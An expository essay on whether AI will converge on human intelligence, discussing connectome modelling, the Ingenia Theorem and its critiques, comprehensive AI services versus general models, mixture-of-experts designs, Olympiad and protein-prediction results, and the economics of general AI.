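The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the usual example of how little a wiring diagram explains. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and in 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the several thousand connections between them. Forty years later, no published model reproduces everything the worm does. One of the most complete attempts, by Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in 2024, simulated 136 of the neurons along with the worm's muscles, body and the fluid around it. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does, but real worms also sleep, lay eggs and learn to avoid bacteria that have made them ill.

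The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured this by switching on neurons one at a time with light and recording how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 300 million times as many as the worm, and nobody has completely mapped how they connect.

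The worm is good evidence that neuroscientists cannot yet copy a nervous system, but weaker evidence that engineers cannot match one. A cheap robot can find its way to a chemical without a model of any worm neuron.

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would work even with perfect data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* they applied the methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and early Atari games. It has 3,510 transistors (tiny switches), and engineers know exactly how it works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results. One method was the lesion study, which infers what a part does from what goes wrong without it. Disabling certain transistors stopped the game Donkey Kong but not two other games. Transistors do simple operations, such as a step in an addition, that have nothing to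 do with any particular game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded from this result that those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

Other methods also found real patterns, including transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. None of them revealed how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out. The comparison is a little unfair to neuroscience, because neighbouring neurons often do similar work, so damage to a brain region is more informative than the loss of one transistor. Doctors have learned a lot about speech and vision from such damage. But these methods could not explain a chip with 3,510 transistors, even with a complete record of its activity, so better recordings will not be enough to explain a brain.

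Understanding human cognition may also be hard for mathematical reasons. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, notes that neuroscientists have looked for links between brain measurements and behaviour for nearly two centuries and found few robust ones, and suggests that computational complexity may put some of them out of reach. A post on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), describes a related result by Patricia Rich and colleagues. According to their analysis, no efficient method can always find an explanation of limited length that fits the data on a cognitive system. This result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not establish how hard the human brain is to explain, but it is a reason to doubt that studying the mind first and building it afterwards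 would be the quicker route.

### Aircraft, evolution and the Bitter Lesson

People who answer no usually point out that aircraft do not copy birds. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* observes that people succeeded in flying once they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, while the Wright brothers used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. Their aircraft flew even though nobody knew how a bird's brain controls its feathers.

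The analogy with flight supports the idea that a machine can be human-level without being human-like. An airliner differs from a bird in its abilities as well as its design, since it can carry hundreds of people across an ocean but cannot land on a branch. But the Wright brothers did need to understand lift. They measured it on many small model wings in a wind tunnel because the published figures had misled them. AI developers have no equally simple quantity to measure, and no theory that reliably predicts which abilities a larger network will have.

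Engineers have sometimes built machines before anyone worked out the theory behind them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained what limits an engine's efficiency. Evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if evolution could do this without foresight, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it too.

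Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012) and warned that it may be subject to the same selection effect that makes human technology a poor guide to how often technology evolves. Suppose that life exists on 10²⁰ planets. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, 10¹⁹ planets will have intelligent beings. If it evolves on one in 10¹⁸, only 100 will. In both cases, those beings will find, as we do, that intelligence evolved on their own planet.

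How much this weakens the argument depends on whether our existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Some philosophers hold that it is. By that rule, if each planet with intelligence has about the same number of observers, our existence favours the first hypothesis over the second by 10¹⁷ to 1. Others reject the rule because it would let us conclude that the universe is full of observers without looking at it.

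Crows and octopuses provide evidence that does not depend on this rule. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent, so the cleverness of these separate lineages suggests that at least some of the steps towards intelligence were not flukes. But it is not evidence about steps that came before the lineages split, or about those that only humans have taken.

Even if evolution was not lucky, it had enormous resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes 10²⁵ neurons alive at one time and about 1,000 operations per second for the simplest simulation of each. Replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would then take about 10³⁷ operations per second, which would require roughly 10²² of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developers cannot find intelligence by repeating evolution, so they need a search that takes far less computation.

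In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that needed much more computation. The same later happened in chess, Go and computer vision. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers like to build in what they know about thinking, which usually helps for a while and then holds progress back. He considers the contents of minds hopelessly complex, and would rather build systems that can find and use such complexity for themselves.

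Rodney Brooks replied in "A Better Lesson", also from 2019, that people still contributed knowledge, but now through the design of the networks and the choice of data. A convolutional network, for instance, works well on photographs partly because its designers knew that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks is right that human understanding is still needed, but it is mostly an understanding of the data and how to train networks, and very little of it is a theory of human thought.

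### A claimed proof that machines cannot learn to behave like people

Sutton's lesson supports convergence in breadth only if machines can learn human abilities with feasible amounts of time and data. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to have proved that creating a thinking machine by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time or data. The paper accepts that human thought may be a form of computation, so it does not say that such a machine is impossible in principle.

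"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real engineer. Her data on human behaviour contain no errors, and she can use any existing or future learning method. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because the thought experiment assumes that the human mind is one.

Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning. They encode each situation, s, as a string of n ones and zeros, and each possible behaviour as another string. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution, 𝒟, which pairs situations with things people might do in them. She has to find a program, A, that is no longer than a fixed limit, K, and that satisfies

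$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat that chance. This margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

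If there are four possible behaviours and people would show only one of them, a random guess is right 25% of the time. For situations described in 100 digits and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to be right only 25.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to produce such a program every time, as long as its probability of doing so is small but not negligible.

The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. A task is tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or 40 trillion years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Van Rooij and colleagues show that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of problems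 that nobody has managed to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string of digits with a yes-or-no label, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

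Suppose, then, that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve the puzzle in the following way:

1. She treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and runs her method on them to get a program.
2. She tests the program on fresh examples and notes how often it is right.
3. She repeats this many times and keeps the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise she answers that none does.

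If a perfect program exists, her method will sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if it succeeds in only 1 run in 100, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no short program can beat chance, none of her runs will produce one. She would therefore solve the puzzle quickly and almost always correctly. But Hirahara's result rules out a fast solution to the puzzle, so her fast method for AI-by-Learning cannot exist.

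Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI people make in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like until someone tests it rigorously but will behave differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They apply the result to language, reasoning and perception as well as to the whole mind. They also think developers could not build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and put them together would be a fast way to make the whole, which the result rules out.

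### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the symbol 𝒟 changes meaning during van Rooij and colleagues' proof. They first use 𝒟 for the distribution of human behaviour. But when Dr Ingenia feeds her method the examples from the puzzle, 𝒟 is any distribution that an efficient process can produce. The proof would therefore not apply to a method that works on human behaviour but fails on the puzzle, because the method only has to work on human behaviour.

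He illustrates the gap with tasks that computers can certainly learn. One is to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with this task throughout would "prove" that the task can't be learned. The same goes for recognising the objects in ImageNet photographs, which neural networks learned to do more than a decade ago.

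The theorem does cover functions such as ciphers. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but without the key no known method can learn to predict its output in a reasonable time, however many examples it gets. Researchers have known about such functions since the 1980s. For the theorem to apply to human behaviour, that behaviour would have to be similarly hard to learn to predict, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. As Guerzhoy points out, chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at have a regular structure, so a learner can rule out most distributions from the start.

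*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives another hard case, text in which a large number comes before its prime factors. A small example is "2021 = 47 × 43". Checking such a line is easy, but experts believe that no efficient method can find the factors when the number is very large. Machines and people would both fail at this, so it would not distinguish them. According to the paper, some kinds of structured text may need far less computation.

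Small changes in the source of the data can also greatly change how many examples a learner needs. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct a task that requires exponentially many examples if they can come from any source, but only polynomially many if an efficient process has to generate them. In another of their tasks, the number jumps from polynomial to exponential when the source becomes only slightly more complex. These results do not refute the Ingenia Theorem, which already assumes an efficient source. But they show that the difficulty of learning a broad class of data can be a poor guide to the difficulty of learning one kind within it.

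A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case doesn't show that typical instances are hard. A type of logic puzzle can be NP-hard even though the one in today's newspaper takes five minutes. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about general intelligence. If a system counts as general only when it does well on every task in a rich enough collection, adding one task designed to defeat it is enough to disqualify it. The paper therefore recommends judging competence over a stated distribution of tasks. The theorem and the no-free-lunch results have the same limitation, since both describe learners that must handle any possible problem.

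Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes every kind of computation, because people can follow any set of rules with pencil and paper. Someone could work through a cipher by hand, and her answers would be as hard to predict as the cipher's output. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include her written steps. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, a machine could not predict her answers, but this failure would be uninteresting because people could not predict them either, and a machine that failed only at this would still match people.

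A repair would also have to account for the assumptions that real learning methods make. Neerlandistiek (2024), summarising a talk by Iris van Rooij, states the theorem with the proviso that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers always make such assumptions when they choose a design. Children presumably have some too, since they learn to behave like people from far less data than a language model gets. No one has established whether a network could have equally suitable assumptions.

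The theorem's low standard creates a further problem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that present systems fail to meet it, which would mean that these systems do not beat chance at human-like behaviour by even a small margin. Yet language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance, and Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and that laboratory tasks are simple. That describes the theorem fairly, but it means that the theorem gives no estimate of the time or computing resources needed for situations of any particular size, including the ones people face.

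Evolution raises another difficulty for claims of this kind. Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if no physical process can tractably produce beings who use language, then something astronomically unlikely happened on Earth. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe would explain why we observe it, but he finds it more reasonable to doubt the unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Neither an astronomically unlikely event nor a fast solution to NP-hard problems is required, because a problem can be intractable in general and easy in the case that matters. Evolution also had a different task from Dr Ingenia's, since it only had to produce animals that survived and had no record of human behaviour to reproduce.

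Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a rejoinder. His main objection looks decisive. The theorem shows that no method can learn every behaviour that an efficient process could generate, but it does not show that human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn it, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Evidence from actual systems will probably do more than a proof to settle the question, because a proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

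### Where ignorance about the mind matters

Of the ways AI might converge on human intelligence, matching its breadth depends least on a theory of cognition. To train a system for a task, developers need a way to recognise success, and they often have one without knowing how people succeed. For example, a program can check a proof. Not knowing how people think is a bigger problem where they use several abilities together in ways that no one has listed. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of someone who plays chess, works out why her opponent has stormed out of the room, and later uses the incident in a novel. No benchmark could cover every such combination, so a system might pass all existing tests and still have gaps that researchers with a theory of cognition would have known to look for.

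Convergence in profile would require developers to know what people are good and bad at. Psychologists can measure this without knowing the cause, but they rely on theory to decide which tasks test the same ability, a choice that affected GPT-5's total in the ten-domain profile. Developers would also have to reproduce human weaknesses. They could train a model to forget as often as people do, but without a theory of why people forget, the model might forget the wrong things in situations its training data did not cover.

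AI could converge on the mechanisms of human cognition without anyone understanding them, just as evolution produced brains that no one understood. But it would be hard to know that this had happened. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the problem with two ways of sorting a list. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and puts it in its place among those already sorted. A computer, a brain or a system of water pipes could carry out either method. Both give the same result, so someone who saw only the sorted lists could not tell which method had produced them.

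Timing can distinguish some methods but not others. To sort 1,000 items, bubble sort can need about 500,000 comparisons, while merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs at most about 9,000, so timing would easily tell them apart. But bubble sort and insertion sort both take roughly four times as long when a shuffled list doubles in length, so that pattern doesn't show which one is running. Likewise, reasoning models and people can struggle with the same problems without using the same method.

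Building a machine that convincingly matched human cognition would not explain how cognition works. Van Rooij and colleagues use the term "makeism" for the belief that people can build cognition and that building it would be enough to explain it. They reject both claims, but only their case against the first depends on the Ingenia Theorem. If developers trained a network that happened to work as the brain does, they would at first have two systems that nobody understood instead of one. The network would be easier to study, though, because they could record every connection in it and repeat an experiment a million times, which no one can do with a person.

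Researchers could also use networks to test their methods for comparing minds, as Jonas and Kording did with the chip. They could build some networks that use bubble sort and others that use merge sort, then check whether a similarity measure distinguishes the two groups. If it doesn't, a high similarity score between a language model and a brain would be poor evidence that they think alike.

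## Will one general system replace many specialised ones?

If developers can recognise success at each task, they could cover the range of human abilities by building a separate program for each one. AI as a whole would then match our breadth, even though no single system would. Some researchers expect this and others recommend it, but the largest developers now concentrate on single models that do many things.

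### General intelligence as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the most detailed account of this alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the services that AI systems provide to users, such as translating text or recognising images. AI can also take over the tasks involved in building AI, including choosing a network design, training the network and testing it. Drexler predicts that the result will be comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a growing collection of services that includes developing new ones. In slides for a workshop that year, he wrote that comprehensiveness plays the same role in CAIS as generality does in AGI.

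He pictures every task as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks are close together. Each service covers part of this space, as a tile covers part of a floor. To match a request to a service, a computer can describe both with lists of numbers and pick the service whose list is closest to the request's. Suppose someone wants to estimate the distances to objects in a photograph of a desert. The nearest service may be a network that estimates distances in city streets, and a developer could use that network as it is or retrain it. If no service is close enough, a slower and more expensive one trains a new network, and if that fails, a research service looks for a new design.

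Drexler argues that such a collection would be a general intelligence, because it could learn and apply an indefinitely wide range of skills. But it would not have to be a single agent with goals of its own. He points out that a machine can stop learning once it is trained, and can know a great deal without wanting anything. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but its only task is to translate the sentence it is given.

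In 2019 Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Soon a single language model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and he has since acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to do such jobs. His claim about agents has held up better, because a general model can still do a limited job for each user and then stop.

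Korteling and colleagues predicted in 2021 that AI would affect society in the short and medium term mainly through connected narrow systems, and that AGI would often be unnecessary. Because of Moravec's paradox, they thought a human-like partner would be very hard to build, and it would add little because people can already do what it does. They expected more benefit from machines that are good at what people do badly, and they noted that many limited inventions have changed the world.

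They also conceded that a general system would need far fewer people to handle the work left over between its parts, and that narrow systems cope badly with unstructured tasks and unexpected events. This weakness is serious because so much office work is of these kinds. If ten programs work in sequence with ten handovers, and each handover passes on everything the next step needs 95% of the time, the whole chain will work only about 60% of the time.

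### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They reject checklists of skills because the number of possible skills has no limit. They also reject human performance as the standard, because a system that practises against itself can exceed human performance without imitating anyone.

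Learning speed is hard to compare when systems use different amounts of computing. Suppose one system masters a new board game in an hour on 10,000 chips, and another takes a week on one chip. The first learns 168 times as fast but uses about 60 times as much computing. Chollet's definition of intelligence adjusts for differences in practice and prior knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic limits on resources but do not specify those limits or say who decides which tasks are useful.

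They argue for specialisation partly from biology and economics. An organism that can live in many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them, and firms that perform too poorly in their market disappear. They add that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They conclude that separate AIs should fold proteins and laundry, since a single system would probably do neither as well as a specialist.

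The argument about energy is weak for a finite list of useful tasks, especially if learning one helps with another. A specialised system can also be replaced by a general one even if it is better at its task. Smartphones replaced most cheap cameras, alarm clocks and road maps because one adequate device was more convenient than several better ones.

There is also a tension in the goal itself, because a single system that could learn any useful task faster than people would be general by many definitions, including one close to Chollet's. Goldfeder and colleagues mainly object to expecting one trained system to perform every task well. A general learner that produced a thousand specialised systems would satisfy them, and it would also fit Drexler's description of a service that develops services.

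### When learning one task helps or harms another

Whether one network can match many specialists depends on what happens when tasks share its connections. During training, each task has a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how its error would change if each connection became slightly stronger. Training moves the connections in the opposite direction to reduce the error. If a network trains on two tasks at once, the error on the first, L₁, changes by approximately

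$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\,\big(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1\cdot g_2\big)$$

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two tasks, and η is the size of the training step. The first term in the brackets is the improvement the task would get if it were trained alone. The second is the effect of the other task, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results.

If a network has only two connections, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (2, 1), the second term is 2, so the first task improves three times as fast as it would alone. This is positive transfer, which happens when tasks share structure, as French and Spanish do. If g₂ is instead (−2, 1), the second term is −2, so the error on the first task rises by η while the error on the second falls by 3η. This is negative transfer, which happens when two tasks require the same connections to do different things.

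Goldfeder and colleagues cite negative transfer as a reason to prefer specialists, but the problem is smaller in larger networks. In 2019 Naveen Arivazhagan and colleagues trained one network to translate between English and 102 other languages. Sharing the network improved translation for languages with little training data but tended to worsen it for those with plenty. The same year, Yanping Huang and colleagues trained a network with six billion parameters on over 100 languages, and it translated better than separate networks for each pair of languages. It was also much bigger than any of those networks, so the result does not show that sharing has no drawbacks.

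Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 when they mixed different kinds of data, such as text, speech and images. The kinds competed in small models but could help each other in large ones. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on both speech and text did better than comparable models trained on only one. These results weaken the argument that tasks must compete for capacity. But a larger network usually takes more computing each time someone uses it, which is still an argument for specialised systems.

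### Specialists inside one model

Mixture-of-experts models reduce that cost by using only part of the network at a time. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them will process each token. The router gives every expert a score, selects the k experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

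In this formula, x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that output. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers use eight of 256 selectable experts at a time, plus one separate expert that is always active.

Goldfeder and colleagues see developers' use of routing as an admission that networks work best when they specialise internally. They cite the Switch Transformer, which William Fedus and colleagues designed mainly to add parameters without adding computation for each token. The savings in computation alone could therefore explain why developers use routing.

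The experts often do not specialise by subject. Albert Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the Mixtral model in 2024, reported no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. Biology and philosophy papers, for example, went to much the same experts. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation by type of text in another model, OLMoE, so the result depends on the model's design and training.

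Experts also train together and share the rest of the network, so a developer cannot simply remove one and sell it as a biology service. Mixture-of-experts models are better evidence that a general model benefits from internal divisions than that separate specialists will replace it. Still, Drexler observes that a router and his system for matching requests to services can both work by comparing lists of numbers. One general model differs from a well-coordinated collection of specialists partly in how much the parts share.

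### The Mathematical Olympiad

General models have quickly caught up with specialised systems in competition mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day and seven points per problem.

| Year | System | Method | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Specialist systems that used formal languages | 28 (silver standard) |
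| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Language model with extra mathematical training | 35 (gold standard) |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | Language model | 35 (gold standard) |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) and dots.note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | AI models that worked without human help | 42 each |

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which learned to write formal proofs by reinforcement learning, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved geometry problems. People first had to translate the problems into languages that let a computer check every step. Together the systems solved four problems and finished one point short of gold. According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), they took two to three days, far longer than the students had.

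In 2025 Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It worked within the students' time limit and explored several possible solutions in parallel (Maginative, 2025). According to IT-Online, the competition's coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as for students. OpenAI's model got the same score. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models failed only on problem 6.

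Gemini Deep Think can be called a general model only with some qualification. Willison describes it as a "custom research model", and Google DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. But the approach extended beyond mathematics. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) report that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level in programming two months after the Olympiad, and that this work built directly on the Olympiad result.

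Specialist systems had not reached their limit either. Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in a formal language, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. A computer could verify its proofs, whereas people had to read those of the language models.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies reported perfect scores for their AI models at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, with the first perfect score by an AI model, but HotNews.ro reports the same score for Huawei. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their answers by a deadline.

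The investor Deedy Das then announced that four more models had scored 42, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic and one from Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematical AI. These scores are less reliable because AI agents based on Claude did the marking, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out. The Olympiad can no longer show whether general or specialist models are better at mathematics, because both kinds now get full marks. It does show that a model no longer needs to specialise in mathematics to reach that level.

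### Proteins and laundry

Specialised systems still lead in predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and these systems predict the positions of its atoms from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, learned from about 170,000 known structures and from comparisons of related proteins. The comparisons help because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other. Pairs that change together across many species are therefore likely to be close together.

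As of 2026, no published result seems to show a general language model predicting structures as accurately as the best specialist systems without calling one of them. The task does not suit a model trained mainly on text, because the answer consists of thousands of precise coordinates and ordinary writing contains very little information about those coordinates.

But the specialised systems have become broader. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, predicts both the structure that a protein and a small molecule form together and how strongly they bind. These tasks share the same chemistry, so it makes sense for one model to learn them together.

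AlphaFold 3 also has fewer assumptions about proteins built into its design than AlphaFold 2. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' response to Sutton's Bitter Lesson. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build such a system, but think the system will still benefit from training specifically on proteins.

The evidence on laundry is less favourable to them. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a robot model built on a general model of images and text. The company wanted it to do housework on mobile robots, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and pictures from the web. The model could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. It did considerably worse when the researchers left out the data from other robots, which is clear evidence of positive transfer.

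Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, and the robots still made mistakes. But its earlier model, π0, which could fold laundry, also started from a general model of images and text. A laundry-folding robot apparently benefits from much of the same training as a chatbot, even if it gains nothing from learning about proteins.

### Why companies build general models

A general model can be worth building even if specialists would do each job better, because the developer can sell it in many markets. If a general model costs $600 million to train and a specialist for each market costs $20 million, the general model is cheaper for a developer that wants to serve more than 30 markets. It can also handle requests too rare to cover the cost of training a specialist.

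The cost of running the models can reverse this for very common tasks. If the general model costs one cent per answer and the specialist a tenth of a cent, a customer who needs ten billion answers a year would save $90 million by using the specialist, more than four times the cost of training it. These figures are invented, but they suggest why both kinds of system can survive. Developers can also produce specialists more cheaply by training a general model first and then adapting smaller copies of it to particular jobs.

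The leading laboratories also want to build general systems as a goal in itself. AGI is part of OpenAI's mission, and even Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaProof, a system specialised for formal proofs, opened with the promise of AGI that could reason mathematically. This goal affects which projects get money and staff, but it is not evidence that the laboratories can achieve it.

Because of wages, this effort goes towards things people already do. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that technologists, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to imitate human abilities. Researchers like human performance as a target because it is clear and impressive. Businesses with large wage bills look for ways to reduce them, which is easier than inventing new ways of working. Governments often tax income from work more heavily than income from capital,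 which makes replacing workers more attractive.

The trap is that when machines can replace people, those people lose the bargaining power to demand a share of the wealth the machines create. Brynjolfsson prefers AI that lets people do new things. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and much more leisure, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

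In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb dispute the distinction between replacing people and extending their abilities. They argue that automating one task can make people better at others, and that the effect on inequality depends on whose tasks a machine takes over. Satellite navigation, for example, replaced a skill that London taxi drivers spent years acquiring, but allowed many other people to earn money by driving. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, they add that a tool that helps only people with rare and valuable skills could increase inequality.

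This is a good reply to the idea that imitating human abilities must harm workers, but it does not show that the gains will usually outweigh the losses. Agrawal and colleagues' mechanism needs some tasks to remain with people. The driver with a navigation device still has a job because a person has to drive. If a general model could do all the tasks in a job, including the new ones that automation creates, the worker would have no tasks left for it to help with.

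Neither side's argument depends on whether AI is general. A narrow system can replace workers, as automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators, and a general model can help a doctor or programmer who remains in charge. But if Brynjolfsson is right about the incentives, they push AI towards human breadth, at least in paid work. They are no reason to expect a human-like profile of abilities.

### General models that use specialist tools

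Many recent systems combine a general model with specialised programs. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues used a team of AI agents based on GPT-4o, a general language model, to design nanobodies, small proteins that can bind to a virus. The agents chose a set of specialist programs, including a version of AlphaFold, to propose and assess changes to known nanobodies. Two of their 92 designs showed improved binding to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. A human researcher gave the agents occasional guidance.

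Goldfeder and colleagues could count this as a success for specialisation, because they allow that a general system might match a protein specialist if it contained specialised parts, and they recommend combining specialists into larger systems. But if every specialised part supports their view, whether a separate program or a few connections inside a network, hardly any successful general system could be evidence against it.

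A fairer test is where the system learned each skill. In Swanson's project, the knowledge of protein structure came from specialist programs, and GPT-4o could not have supplied it. The ability to plan the work, choose the programs and interpret their results came from general training. The project therefore counts against both the idea that one trained network will do everything best and the idea that narrow systems can do without a general one. It fits Drexler's account fairly well, since he expected some services to coordinate others, although he did not expect a general language model to do it.

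For convergence in breadth, it matters little whether an ability is in the general model or in a tool it calls, since people use tools too. But the tool must be available and the model must call it when needed, so a collection of excellent specialists does not by itself enable a system to handle a new problem.

General models may absorb some of these tools, just as they have already removed the need for a separate system for Olympiad problems. Developers could try the same with proteins by training a general model on large numbers of protein structures, but they have little reason to while calling a specialised system is cheap and gives a better answer.

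## How far off is AI with human breadth?

Some researchers say AI with human breadth already exists, and others do not expect it until the second half of this century. They disagree about both how fast AI will improve and what would count as human breadth. Changing only the wording of the question can move a forecast by decades.

### The claim that it is already here

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and drop requirements they consider unfair. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they hold that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. No person is perfect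 or masters every subject either.

They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of Turing tests, more often than they picked the actual humans. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The four researchers say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They rely on behaviour because when we judge other people, we don't "peer inside their heads" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

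The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only together with what we know about its source. An enormous look-up table could in principle contain a good answer to every question without being intelligent. He is mainly objecting to crediting a model with real thought, which leaves open whether the model can do the tasks.

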